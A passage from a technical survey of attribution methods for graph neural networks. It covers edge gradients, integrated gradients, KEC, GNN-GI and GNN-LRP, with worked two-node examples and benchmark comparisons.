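Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, also scored edges, using networks whose edges have their own features. They believed their work was the first to focus on explanation techniques for such networks, though Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already studied how to locate the groups of atoms responsible for a chemical property.

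Their toy task simulates an infection. Each person is sick or healthy, and immune or not, and each edge is either virtual or a real contact. A sick person infects every non-immune person connected to them by a real contact. A one-layer network learns to predict who is sick after one step. Because the rule is known, one can check each explanation against the true cause.

Baldassarre and Azizpour compared sensitivity analysis, guided backpropagation (which removes negative gradients during the backward pass) and LRP. All three identified the relevant nodes and edges, but in one example sensitivity analysis gave a high score to the newly infected node, because the node would have ended up sicker if it had started sicker. Guided backpropagation identified the source of the infection but gave very little importance to the edge. LRP gave positive relevance to the sick neighbour and the real contact,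 and negative relevance to the node's healthy initial state. Baldassarre and Azizpour found LRP's explanation the most natural, but they judged from individual cases and did not score the methods.

The LRP result also depends on how the data are encoded. Baldassarre and Azizpour coded binary features as $-1$ and $+1$ instead of 0 and 1, which makes it easier for relevance to reach the input. If "healthy" were coded as 0, a score that has the input as a factor would give the healthy state zero relevance, even if the network computed the same function.

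The way a node combines messages also affects the explanation. With max pooling, a node takes only the largest incoming value, so if two neighbours are sick, all three methods credit just one of them. Sum pooling spreads the credit over both, which makes the network easier to explain, but in this case the network was also less accurate, as it made a wrong prediction for an immune node among many sick neighbours.

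On a second task, predicting the water solubility of about 1,000 organic compounds, LRP gave positive relevance to OH groups and negative relevance to non-polar aromatic rings, in line with textbook chemistry. To test this, Baldassarre and Azizpour altered one molecule by hand, turning single carbon–oxygen bonds into double bonds and removing oxygen atoms in order of relevance, and the predicted solubility fell. They could not automate the test because deleting an arbitrary atom usually leaves an invalid molecule, whereas an image with a greyed-out pixel is still an image.

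The edge scores in both tasks are for edge *features*, such as the type of a bond. If the edges have no features, or all have the same ones, neither gradients nor relevance propagate to them, even though the presence of an edge is informative. Baldassarre and Azizpour suggested collecting the relevance at each step of message passing to identify the important connections from the intermediate layers. The other way to score such edges is to differentiate with respect to the adjacency matrix.

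### A benchmark with known answers

In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues compared attribution methods on four GNN architectures, using tasks for which the correct attribution can be computed. In some tasks, the model predicts whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, or both a fluoride and a carbonyl group, and the correct attribution is the atoms of those groups. In others, it predicts the role of a node in a small pattern attached to a random graph.

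They trained 195 configurations for each combination of architecture, method and task, and kept the most accurate 10%. CAM and integrated gradients agreed best with the known answers. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's distance from a baseline by the average derivative along the straight line between the two, as Bazen and colleagues did for the wage gap. Gradient × input and a network's attention weights, used as scores, were less accurate.

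This is better evidence than a few plausible pictures, but it assumes that an accurate network relies on the atoms that define the label. A network could reach the right answer in another way, and a faithful attribution would then score poorly. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues avoided this assumption in one experiment by training networks to detect a group P on data in which a second group, Q, accompanied P more and more often. As the networks moved towards detecting P and Q together, the attributions from CAM and integrated gradients generally shifted to cover both groups. The paper calls this kind of agreement between attribution quality and model performance "faithfulness", which is different from predicting the effect of removing inputs.

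The benchmark provides little information about edges. It divides each edge's score equally between the two nodes it connects, because the known answers are sets of nodes. Integrated gradients never varies the connections, because its baseline graph keeps them all and changes only the atoms and bonds to "unspecified". One NeurIPS reviewer (2020) objected that the paper considers only the relevant features and leaves out the relevant subgraph.

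Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also had to train their network to treat the baseline as neutral. They added blank baseline graphs to the training data and labelled them positive or negative with equal probability, so that the network would learn to be undecided about them. This is reasonable for someone who trains the network, but it doesn't help explain an existing one.

### Expanding in the edge weights

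To attribute the two-node output to the graph itself, we treat $a$ and $c$ as the inputs. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $2a+4c=6$, and the derivative with respect to $c$ is also 6. Gradient × weight gives each a score of 6, so the total is 12, twice the output. The factor of 2 again follows from Euler's identity, since the output has degree 2 in the weights. A network with $T$ such layers has degree $T$, so the total would be $T$ times the output.

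Halving both scores restores the total, but the score for the edge becomes 3, while removing the edge lowers the output from 6 to 1, a fall of 5. Other reference graphs give other answers:

| Estimate of the edge's effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient × weight at the actual graph | 6 |
| First-order expansion at the graph with self-connections only | 4 |
| First-order expansion at the empty graph ($a=c=0$) | 0 |
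| Integrated gradients from the empty graph | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from the graph with self-connections only | 5 |
| Measured fall in output on removing the edge | 5 |

The third row is zero because every term of the output is a product of two weights, so the output's first derivatives are zero at the empty graph, as those of $x_1x_2$ were at zero. Schnake and colleagues therefore consider a first-order analysis of the graph unsuitable.

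*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the network is linear, the error comes only from using the same edge in several layers. If each layer has its own copy of the edge weight, the gradient for one copy equals the effect of removing the edge from that layer alone. In the example, each copy scores 3, but removing both lowers the output by 5, not by their sum of 6, because the feature that goes from A to B and back uses the edge twice, so its contribution of 1 is counted in both scores.

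#### Edges are present or absent

A derivative describes a small change in a weight, but a chemical bond or a citation is either there or not. With $c=1$, the output is $a^2+4a+1$, and the exact effect of reducing the edge weight from 1 to $1-\epsilon$ is

$$f(1)-f(1-\epsilon) = 6\epsilon - \epsilon^2 .$$

The first-order estimate is $6\epsilon$. Its error is 0.01 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, which is small compared with the effect of 0.59, but the error grows to 1 for a full removal.

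The first-order estimate can even have the wrong sign. If B's feature is changed from 2 to $-0.75$, the output becomes $a^2 - 1.5a + 1$. Removing the edge then raises the output from 0.5 to 1, but the derivative at $a=1$ is $+0.5$, so the first-order estimate is that removal lowers the output by 0.5. Attacks that alter a few edges of a GNN's input graph have the same problem when they choose edges by gradient. *EvA* (2025), which searches for such attacks without gradients, notes that changing an edge can move the loss against the gradient's prediction, and that two changes together may reverse the effect that each has alone.

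Removing an edge may also switch ReLUs on or off, which adds the same kind of error that occurs with images. The errors in the example arise without any ReLU, so staying within a region where the network is linear in the node features does not prevent them.

#### Absent edges get no score

We can add a third node, C, with feature 10, a self-connection of weight 1 and no edge to the others. If an edge of weight $d$ joined C to A, the output would be $6+20d+d^2$. The derivative at $d=0$ is 20, but gradient × weight multiplies it by the edge's current weight, which is zero. The missing edge therefore gets a score of zero, although adding it with weight 1 would raise the output from 6 to 27.

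Whether ignoring missing edges is a fault depends on the question. An explanation of how the network arrived at 6 can leave them out, because no messages passed along them. But if the question is why a molecule is not toxic, or why an account does not look fraudulent, a missing edge may be the main reason. The plain gradient does respond to missing edges, but a graph with 1,000 nodes has almost half a million possible edges, most of them absent.

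#### Normalisation ties the edges together

Graph convolutional networks usually rescale the adjacency matrix so that nodes with many neighbours don't get enormous features. Pope and colleagues use the common version,

$$N(A) = D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,D^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ adds the self-connections and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's degree, the sum of its edge weights including the self-connection. In the two-node graph with $c=1$, both degrees are $1+a$. Each layer therefore divides by $1+a$, and the output is

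$$f = \frac{1+4a+a^2}{(1+a)^2},$$

which is 1.5 at $a=1$. The score of the edge now depends on whether the degrees change along with it:

| | Gradient × weight | Fall in output on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees recomputed | 0 | 0.5 |
| Degrees held fixed | 1.5 | 1.25 |

With recomputed degrees, the gradient is zero, so the edge seems irrelevant. Strengthening the edge slightly would bring more of B's larger feature to A, but it would also reduce the weight of everything else A receives, and at $a=1$ the two effects cancel. Removing the edge entirely lowers the output because the weights of the self-connections rise from one half to one. According to *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022), removing an edge in a larger graph also raises the normalised weights of all the edges next to it.

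Both rows are legitimate. Recomputing the degrees shows how the network would respond to a different graph, while holding them fixed shows how much the messages along this edge contributed. An explanation should state which one it uses, because the scores can differ as much as they do here. The choice can easily go unnoticed in software, where it depends on whether the code differentiates before or after the normalisation.

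#### No reference graph is neutral

An empty graph may be unlike anything the network saw in training, whereas a black image is at least a possible photograph. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) warns that using zero as the baseline for edges changes the graph's degree statistics, which may itself affect the network's output.

The same paper points out a further problem with integrated gradients in networks with several layers. Halfway between the empty graph and the real one, every edge is half present, so information that crosses many edges is much weaker than information that crosses one, and its importance comes out too low. If the self-connections stay at 1, each edge on a route across $k$ different edges gets $1/k$ of the route's value. This share underestimates the effect of removing the edge, because removing any one edge destroys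 the whole route. The shares seem a fair way to divide the credit, since they add up to the route's value, but no set of scores can both add up this way and predict the effect of removing each edge when $k>1$.

### Linear in the features but not in the graph

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, turned the contrast between features and edges into a general statement about ReLU graph convolutional networks. Fix which neurons are active, and a two-layer network reduces to

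$$F(X,A) = \Lambda_1\big(N(A)\,\Lambda_0(N(A)\,X\,W_0)\,W_1\big),$$

where $X$ contains the node features, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the trained weights, and $\Lambda_0$ and $\Lambda_1$ set the inactive neurons to zero. The features $X$ appear once, so the network is locally linear in them. The normalised matrix $N(A)$ appears twice, so the network is not locally linear in $A$, apart from special cases such as a network whose neurons are all inactive.

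They conclude that the network is locally linear in $A$ only if it has a single graph convolution. Their proof treats $N(A)$ as linear in $A$, which requires holding the degrees fixed. If the degrees are recomputed, even one layer applied to the two-node graph gives a nonlinear function, $(1+2a)/(1+a)$. The conclusion about deeper networks doesn't depend on whether the degrees are held fixed.

#### Measuring unfaithfulness

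Wang and colleagues then measure how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing the graph. They treat the explanation as a simple function $p$ that should change by the same amount as the network $F$. Draw random changes $\epsilon_X$ to the features and $\epsilon_A$ to the edge weights, and average the squared discrepancy:

$$\Delta(p) = \mathbb E\Big[\big(p(X,A)-p(X-\epsilon_X,A-\epsilon_A)\big)-\big(F(X,A)-F(X-\epsilon_X,A-\epsilon_A)\big)\Big]^2 .$$

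The best possible value of the measure is zero. For ordinary attributions, $p$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the measure compares the total attributed to the input changes with the true change in output. Unlike faithfulness correlation, it penalises attributions that have the right proportions but the wrong size.

The distribution of changes strongly affects the result. In the two-node example, the gradient's error is $\epsilon^2$, so its squared error is $\epsilon^4$. If $\epsilon$ is uniform between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the average squared error is 0.0125. If the change instead keeps or removes the edge with equal probability, the average is 0.5, 40 times as large.

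#### A polynomial surrogate

Because a network with $M$ graph convolutions is roughly a polynomial of degree $M$ in the adjacency matrix, Wang and colleagues approximate it by one. Their method, *K-hop Explanation with a Convolutional Core* (KEC), uses the surrogate

$$p(X,A) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} e_v^\top\, N(A^k)\, X\, w_k .$$

The vector $e_v$ selects the node whose prediction needs explaining. Each entry of $A^k$ is the number of $k$-step routes between two nodes, so the $k$-th term connects the node directly to every node $k$ steps away. The vectors $w_k$ are the only unknowns.

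Since $p$ is linear in them, finding the best values is an ordinary least-squares problem. Let $W$ stack the vectors $w_k$, let $\phi$ contain the changes in the terms that multiply them, and let $\delta$ be the change in the network's output. Then

$$W^* = \big(\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E[\phi\,\delta].$$

Wang and colleagues estimate both averages from 200 random changes per node and discard directions in which the samples contain almost no information.

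The tests of KEC used BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph with house-shaped patterns attached, and the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, where the task is to predict a paper's topic. The table shows the average unfaithfulness when each edge weight changes by up to 0.5, and when a random half of the edges are removed. "Best linear fit" is a least-squares fit with one score per edge.

| | BA-Shapes, small changes | BA-Shapes, removal | Cora, small changes | Cora, removal | Citeseer, small changes | Citeseer, removal |
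|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.19 | 1.57 | 0.00073 | 0.38 | 0.00037 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.59 | 6.49 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Best linear fit | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.0023 | 0.45 | 0.00079 | 0.16 |
| KEC | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.00043 | 0.06 | 0.00018 | 0.04 |

The gradient is accurate on the citation networks when the changes are small, but on Cora its error is more than 500 times as large for removals as for small changes. KEC's error on Cora is lower than the plain gradient's by a factor of 1.7 for small changes and about 6 for removals, although Wang and colleagues describe KEC as up to three orders of magnitude more faithful than earlier methods.

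KEC also has an advantage in this comparison because the formula for $W^*$ minimises the quantity in the table, so it should do well. The gradient uses no samples and still comes close for small changes. Showing that KEC is more faithful in general would require a test it wasn't fitted to, such as removing edges in an order set by its scores.

The linear fit has the same advantage in principle, but on Cora it does worse than the gradient in both columns. The gradient is also a linear explanation, so linearity can't be the cause. The fit has to score about 415 edges from only 200 samples, so it probably missed the best linear scores by a wide margin. KEC has even more unknowns on Cora, two for each of 1,433 node features, but after fitting on only 100 samples, its errors for small edge changes stayed below 0.001 on 3,000 test samples. This suggests that the polynomial form captures some of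 the network's real behavior.

The BA-Shapes results support the same conclusion, but here the linear fit does better than KEC on removals. All nodes in BA-Shapes have the same features, so each of KEC's three terms has only one effective unknown, and three numbers must describe every possible change to the graph. The linear fit has one number per edge.

Integrated gradients from an all-zero matrix performed worst of these methods in every column. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which they consider too far from any meaningful graph, and a random baseline did reduce the error for small changes on Cora from 0.21 to 0.004. But the test also suits the method poorly, because it measures the effect of changes near the input, whereas integrated gradients accounts for the whole difference between the baseline and the input. In the two-node example, the average derivative from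 the empty graph is 3 and the derivative at the actual graph is 6, so integrated gradients would predict half the effect of a small change even though its scores sum to the correct total.

When Wang and colleagues changed node features and edge weights together, the plain gradient beat KEC on both citation networks. On Cora, with the larger changes, the gradient scored 0.26 and KEC 0.42 (lower is better). They attribute this to drawing too few samples for so many features, and recommend the gradient when drawing more isn't feasible. They also found that every method became less faithful as training made the network more accurate, presumably because a badly trained network is closer to linear.

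A case study applied the methods to a water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, where a GNN raises an alarm when a reading departs from the GNN's prediction. Two of the attacks set the same flow meter to zero. The gradient method produced noticeably different pictures of these two attacks, which Wang and colleagues count against it. They judged this by eye, because they had no known answers for the influence of each connection.

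The unfaithfulness measure evaluates the surrogate $p$, but KEC's edge scores are the gradient of $p$, which is another first-order approximation. Without normalisation, and with the self-connections included in $A$, a two-term surrogate with $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$ would reproduce the two-node network exactly, so its unfaithfulness would be zero. Its gradient would also equal the network's, so the edge would still get a score of 6, even though removing it would lower the output by 5.

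## Higher-order expansion and relevant walks, 2020–2021

The two-node network has the output $f = c^2 + a^2 + 4ac$, where $a$ is the weight of the edge and $c$ the weight of both self-connections. Every term is a product of two weights, which is why the first-order scores for the edge went wrong. Schnake and colleagues give scores to the products themselves. They expand the output in the graph to an order equal to the network's depth, so that a network with $T$ layers yields scores for groups of $T$ edges. With $a=c=1$, the groups are:

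| Weights in the group | Term | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and $c$ | $c^2$ | 1 |
| $a$ and $a$ | $a^2$ | 1 |
| $a$ and $c$ | $4ac$ | 4 |

Removing the edge sets $a$ to zero, which eliminates the last two rows and lowers the output by 5, not the 6 given by gradient × weight. The group scores also give the correct sign for the change when B's feature is $-0.75$. The scores are then 1, 1 and $-1.5$, so removing the edge should raise the output by 0.5, and it does.

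### Why only one order survives

The general result is Proposition 1 of the same paper. It covers GNNs whose combine steps and readout are piecewise linear and positively homogeneous of degree 1, as a ReLU layer without biases is. The reference point is $s\Lambda$, the actual graph with every weight multiplied by a small positive number $s$. As $s$ goes to zero, every term of the expansion vanishes except those of order $T$, and these add up to the whole output:

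$$f(\Lambda)=\sum_{\mathcal B} R_{\mathcal B},\qquad R_{\mathcal B}=\Big(\prod_{e\in\mathcal B}\frac{\lambda_e^{m_e}}{m_e!}\Big)\Big(\prod_{e\in\mathcal B}\partial_e^{\,m_e}\Big)f .$$

Here $\mathcal B$ is a group of $T$ edges, possibly with repeats. The products run over the distinct edges $e$ in the group, $m_e$ is the number of times $e$ occurs, and $\partial_e$ is the derivative with respect to its weight $\lambda_e$. For the group containing $a$ twice, the second derivative is 2 and the factorial is 2, so the score is 1.

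When the reference graph isn't quite empty, the constant and first-order terms account for some of the output. With $s=0.1$, the two-node expansion has a constant of 0.06, first-order terms totaling 1.08 and second-order terms totaling 4.86, which add up to 6. With $s=0.01$, the second-order terms account for 5.88 of the 6.

Each layer multiplies by $\Lambda$ once and then applies a piecewise linear function, which stays linear as long as the same neurons are active. The output is therefore locally a polynomial in $\Lambda$ of degree at most $T$, and all derivatives beyond the $T$-th are zero.

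Homogeneity eliminates the lower orders. Multiplying $\Lambda$ by $s$ has to multiply the output by $s^T$, and a polynomial can only do this if all its terms have degree $T$. Homogeneity also puts the reference point on the same polynomial piece as the actual graph. When all the weights shrink by one factor, the input to every ReLU gets multiplied by a positive number, so no neuron switches on or off along the way. (The proposition needs the limit because in a completely empty graph every ReLU is exactly at its kink, where it has no gradient.)

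Biases break homogeneity. If the ReLUs in the first layer of the two-node network had a bias of $-1$, they would receive $3s-1$ and switch off when $s$ fell below a third. The norm of a vector is homogeneous but breaks the assumption of piecewise linearity. Schnake and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that predicts a molecule's dipole moment as a vector and outputs its length. They replaced the length with the vector's component along its predicted direction, and held this direction fixed during the explanation.

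The proposition guarantees that the scores add up to the output, but not that they predict the effect of removing an edge. Removing an edge moves the graph in a different direction from uniform shrinking, and neurons may switch on or off along the way. If B's feature is $-2$ and a ReLU follows each layer, both nodes have the value 0 after the first layer, the output is 0, and every group scores 0. Removing the edge raises the output to 1, because A no longer receives B's negative feature.

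In a graph convolutional network, $\Lambda$ is usually the normalised matrix, so the scores hold the nodes' degrees fixed. Every normalised weight in the two-node graph is one half, which reduces the group scores to 0.25, 0.25 and 1. The groups that contain the edge sum to 1.25, which matches the fall in output with fixed degrees but is well above the fall of 0.5 with recomputed degrees.

### From groups of edges to walks

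Computing a $T$-th derivative directly is difficult for a large network. The way around it is to give each layer its own copy of the edge weights, numbered here by layer. The two-node output becomes

$$f = c_1c_2 + a_1a_2 + 2a_1c_2 + 2c_1a_2 ,$$

and each term now belongs to a single walk, a route that a feature takes from the input to the output:

| Walk | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A-A-A | A's feature stays at A | 1 |
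| A-B-A | A's feature goes to B and returns | 1 |
| B-A-A | B's feature crosses in layer 1 | 2 |
| B-B-A | B's feature crosses in layer 2 | 2 |

The walks divide the group with the score of 4 according to the layer in which B's feature crosses the edge. They also explain why attributing the output to node features gave three different answers at three stages of this network. Each answer sums the same four walks by a different node in the walk. Summing by the starting node gives 2 for A and 4 for B, summing by the middle node gives 3 and 3, and summing by the last node gives 6 and 0. Schnake and colleagues point out that summing by the starting node in general reproduces the kind of node scores that Pope and colleagues computed.

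Their Proposition 2 shows that the walk scores add up to the group scores. The derivative with respect to a shared weight is the sum of the derivatives with respect to its copies, so the $T$-th derivative is a sum with one term for each way of assigning the edges to layers. The output is linear in each layer's copy as long as no neuron switches on or off, so differentiating twice within one layer gives zero, and only terms that use every layer exactly once remain. Each ordering of the edges occurs $\prod_e m_e!$ times among these terms, which cancels the factorials in Proposition 1. An ordering in which consecutive edges do not meet at a node contributes nothing, because no feature can travel along it.

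### Nested first-order steps

Since no two derivatives concern the same layer, one can take them one at a time, starting from the output. Let a walk end with the nodes $K$, $L$, $M$, and let $\lambda^\star$ denote a weight that belongs to one particular layer. The last connection gets the score

$$R_{LM}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda^\star_{LM}}\,\lambda^\star_{LM},$$

which is ordinary gradient × input applied to the top layer's connections. This score depends in turn on the connections one layer down, so the next step treats it as the function to explain:

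$$R_{KLM}=\frac{\partial R_{LM}}{\partial \lambda^\star_{KL}}\,\lambda^\star_{KL}.$$

The procedure continues down to the first layer. Schnake and colleagues call it GNN-GI, for gradient × input. In the two-node network, the top step gives 3 to the connection from A and 3 to the connection from B. The next step divides each 3 into 1 for A's initial feature and 2 for B's. The $T$-th-order expansion thus reduces to first-order steps, each needing only a backward pass.

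GNN-GI computes the terms of Proposition 1 exactly, but biases make their sum differ from the output. With a bias of $-1$ in the first layer, both nodes have the value 2 after that layer and the output is 4. The top step correctly gives 2 to each connection. The next step differentiates $c_1+2a_1-1$, which removes the bias, so it still gives 1 and 2. The four walks therefore still add up to 6 instead of 4.

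GNN-GI also relies on gradients, which Balduzzi and colleagues showed become noisy in deep networks. The noise hardly matters in a GNN with two layers. But in VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers that can be treated as a GNN on a lattice of pixels, GNN-GI's arrows from one layer to the next were visibly more erratic than those of its successor.

### GNN-LRP

That successor keeps the nesting and replaces each gradient × input step by a step of layer-wise relevance propagation. A node in a GNN has many neurons, so the notation distinguishes a node $K$ from a neuron $k$ inside it. Let $h_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in node $J$, and $w_{jk}$ the trained weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. For a graph convolutional network the rule is

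$$R_{jKL\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\;R_{kL\ldots},\qquad w^{\wedge}=w+\gamma\max(0,w).$$

The fraction is the LRP-$\gamma$ rule with the edge weight as an extra factor. GNN-LRP adds up only the relevance that neuron $j$ receives from the neurons of node $K$, whereas ordinary LRP adds up the relevance from every node in the layer above. GNN-LRP also keeps the rest of the walk as a label on the relevance. Summing the scores over all $K$ at every layer recovers ordinary LRP.

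The denominator leaves the bias out, so a neuron always passes on all its relevance. In the example with biases, each of the two values of 2 divides in the ratio 1 to 2, so the four walks score 0.67, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.33, for a total of 4. This rule spreads the effect of the bias over the walks in proportion to their contributions. It is more a convention than a finding, since nothing in the network assigns the bias to particular walks.

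Raising $\gamma$ makes the scores less noisy but moves them away from the Taylor terms. For example, the neuron used to compare the LRP rules has weights $(2,-1)$ and inputs $(1,1)$. If it belongs to A and receives its first input from A and its second from B, the walk B-A scores $-1$ at $\gamma=0$, which correctly predicts that removing the edge raises the output by 1. At $\gamma=1$ the score is $-0.33$, which understates the effect by two thirds, and at very large $\gamma$ it is close to zero. Schnake and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 3. In the networks where they varied $\gamma$ between layers, they used higher values in the lower layers.

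They give similar rules for two other architectures, the graph isomorphism network (GIN) and the spectral network. The combine step in a GIN is a small multi-layer network, so LRP first passes the relevance down through its layers and then divides it among the neighbouring nodes. A spectral network uses several matrices derived from the graph, and its rule adds up the contributions of all of them.

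#### Computing one walk

A program does not have to implement the rule by hand, because a modified forward pass makes automatic differentiation carry it out. The relevance of a neuron is its activation times some factor, $R_{kL\ldots}=h_k\,c_{kL\ldots}$. In terms of these factors the rule reads

$$c_{jKL\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}u_k\,c_{kL\ldots}\,\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial h_j},\qquad u_k=h_k/p_k,$$

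where $p_k$ is the denominator of the rule. This resembles the chain rule, except that it differentiates $p_k$ instead of $h_k$, multiplies by the ratio $u_k$, and stays within one node. Three lines replace each combine step:

$$\begin{aligned}
P_t &= Z_t W_t^{\wedge},\\
Q_t &= P_t\odot\big[\sigma(Z_tW_t)\oslash P_t\big]_{\text{const}},\\
H_t &= Q_t\odot M_K+\big[Q_t\big]_{\text{const}}\odot(1-M_K).
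\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\oslash$ means entry-by-entry division, and the software treats anything in square brackets as a constant during differentiation. The first line applies the modified weights. The second multiplies the result by a ratio that restores the true activations, so the network's output doesn't change. In the third line, $M_K$ is a mask with ones for the neurons of node $K$ and zeros elsewhere, so the gradient passes only through $K$.

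With one mask per layer, the backward pass follows a single walk. The walk's score is the gradient with respect to the starting node's features, multiplied by those features and summed. For the walk B-A-A in the two-node network, the mask after the first layer keeps A and blocks B. The gradient with respect to B's feature is then $a_1c_2=1$, and multiplying it by the feature gives a score of 2. Leaving out a layer's mask adds up the scores of the walks through all the nodes at that layer, which helps when only part of the walk matters.

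### What remains of the justification

GNN-LRP has no closed formula like that of Proposition 1 once $\gamma$ is above zero. Schnake and colleagues justify it by deep Taylor decomposition instead, in an argument with three steps:

1. Assume that the relevance arriving at neuron $k$ has the form $h_k\,c_{kL\ldots}$, where the factor $c_{kL\ldots}$ is approximately constant nearby.
2. Treat this relevance as a function of the connections into neuron $k$, hold the factor constant, and apply an LRP rule to divide the relevance among the connections.
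3. Add up the results over the neurons of node $K$, and check that they again have the form $h_j\,c_{jKL\ldots}$ with an approximately constant factor.

If the third step succeeds, its result can serve as the assumption for the next layer down. For the graph convolutional network, the new factor is

$$c_{jKL\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}\lambda_{JK}\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}\;\frac{\sigma\big(\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}h_{j'}w_{j'k}\big)}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}h_{j'}w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\;c_{kL\ldots}.$$

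It depends on the activations only through nested sums, and the paper treats this weak dependence as sufficient. The 2018 tutorial on DTD used the same argument for ordinary networks, but the argument is somewhat weaker here because the outer sum covers the neurons of one node instead of a whole layer. The synthetic test networks had 32 or 128 neurons per node, but the sentiment network had only 10, so changes are less likely to average out.

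A graph has one weight for the connection between two nodes, but in the second step the derivation gives every pair of neurons its own copy of that weight and lets the copies vary independently. Schnake and colleagues show that with a single weight per connection, LRP-$\gamma$ yields a rule without the required product form, so the argument cannot continue to the next layer.

The drawback is that the reference points are no longer graphs. Suppose one neighbour sends both features, $(1,1)$, to the neuron with weights $(2,-1)$. With $\gamma=1$, the root has a connection of weight 0.33 for the first feature and 0.67 for the second. No graph can contain such a connection, just as no input could produce the root points in the copying network. With $\gamma=0$, both weights shrink to zero, which corresponds to a graph without that connection.

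The 2022 proofs apply directly to the assumption in the first step. Sixt and Landgraf note that the factor can't be constant over all inputs, since a different input may produce a completely different output and hence a different amount of relevance. The factor may be constant locally, but in their test most of the $\gamma=1$ roots lay where the network had a different gradient. They tested an ordinary network, so their percentages don't apply to GNNs, but GNN-LRP also does nothing to keep its roots in the region where the gradient is the same.

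With $\gamma=0$ and no biases, GNN-LRP coincides with GNN-GI, and Propositions 1 and 2 justify it without any root points. For larger $\gamma$, relevance is still conserved, because the fractions in the rule add up to 1. But the derivation by itself gives no reason to prefer $\gamma=2$ to $\gamma=0$ or to believe an individual score. In that case, GNN-LRP provides a finer breakdown of LRP's relevance, which can be no more faithful than the LRP rule it uses.

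In *FlowX*, Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) object more broadly that GNN-LRP is a gradient × input scheme, and that such schemes fail tests that randomise the network's weights. This is unconvincing for $\gamma=0$, where the scores depend on the weights of every layer. The objection is stronger for a large $\gamma$, which brings the rule close to $z^+$. Even then, a GNN with two or three layers may be too shallow for the relevance to mix very far, and for VGG-16 Schnake and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero in the fully connected layers at the top, where mixing does the most damage.

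### Node flipping

The theory does not settle which scores to trust, so the experiments matter more. Schnake and colleagues adapted the removal tests used for images to graphs by adding and removing nodes. In the activation task, they start from an empty graph and repeatedly add the node that should raise the output most, according to the explanation. In the pruning task, they start from the full graph and repeatedly remove the node whose loss should change the output least, according to the explanation.

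Both tasks require an estimate of what a part of the graph contributes. For node scores, the estimate is the sum of the scores of the nodes in that part, and for edge scores, it is the sum over the edges. For walks, it is the sum over the groups whose edges all lie inside the part. In the two-node network, the output is 1 if only A remains. The walk estimate is also 1, because the only walk left is A-A-A, which has a score of 1. The node estimate is 2, because the score of A includes the walk that passes through B.

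At each step they record the network's true output on the altered graph, then average it over the whole sequence and over many graphs. In the pruning task they instead record the distance from the original output. A good explanation therefore scores high on activation and low on pruning.

The synthetic data consist of two classes of 20-node graphs. In the first class, each new node attaches to one existing node, more likely one that already has many neighbours, so hubs form. In the second, new nodes are more likely to attach to existing nodes with few neighbours, and every fifth new node attaches to two of them. The nodes have no features. A two-layer GIN distinguishes the classes with over 95% accuracy.

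The comparison includes GNNExplainer, which optimises an edge mask for each graph to maximise the output. It also includes gradient × input and LRP scores for the initial node features. The table lists results for the GIN, VGG-16 and a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences.

| | GIN, activation | Sentiment, activation | VGG-16, activation | GIN, pruning | Sentiment, pruning | VGG-16, pruning |
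|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node scores, gradient × input | 2.96 | 19.34 | 9.46 | 3.96 | 21.43 | 10.02 |
| Node scores, LRP | 3.60 | 19.58 | 13.18 | 3.20 | 21.16 | 6.67 |
| GNN-GI | 3.23 | 19.95 | 12.03 | 3.22 | 20.72 | 7.78 |
| GNN-LRP | 3.92 | 20.05 | 14.04 | 2.85 | 20.12 | 6.05 |
| GNNExplainer | 3.81 | 20.23 | – | 3.05 | 20.37 | – |
| Random order | 1.39 | 15.27 | 7.90 | 4.89 | 22.89 | 11.47 |

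GNN-LRP has the best score in every column except sentiment activation, where GNNExplainer leads. In the full comparison, which covers seven networks and both tasks, GNN-LRP comes first or joint first in 13 of 14 cases. Schnake and colleagues call it systematically the best method, which fairly describes the ranking. However, the published averages have no error estimates, and some of the margins are small. On sentiment activation, for example, even the weakest method achieves about four fifths of the best method's improvement over a random order.

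Comparing the top four methods in the table separates the effect of using walks from the effect of using LRP. On VGG-16 pruning, switching from gradient × input to LRP improves the node scores by 3.35, while switching from node scores to walks improves LRP by only another 0.62. On sentiment pruning, the walks help more than LRP does, with an improvement of 1.04 compared to 0.27. This makes sense if the sentiment of a sentence depends on combinations of words, as the paper suggests.

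The synthetic results are harder to interpret because those networks have biases, which training kept at zero or below. Proposition 1 is therefore not exact for them, and GNN-GI's totals can be wrong. GNN-LRP's lead over GNN-GI may come as much from how it treats biases as from less noisy gradients. On one of the synthetic networks, a graph convolutional network, GNN-GI did slightly worse at activation than plain node scores with the same gradients (1.86 against 2.00).

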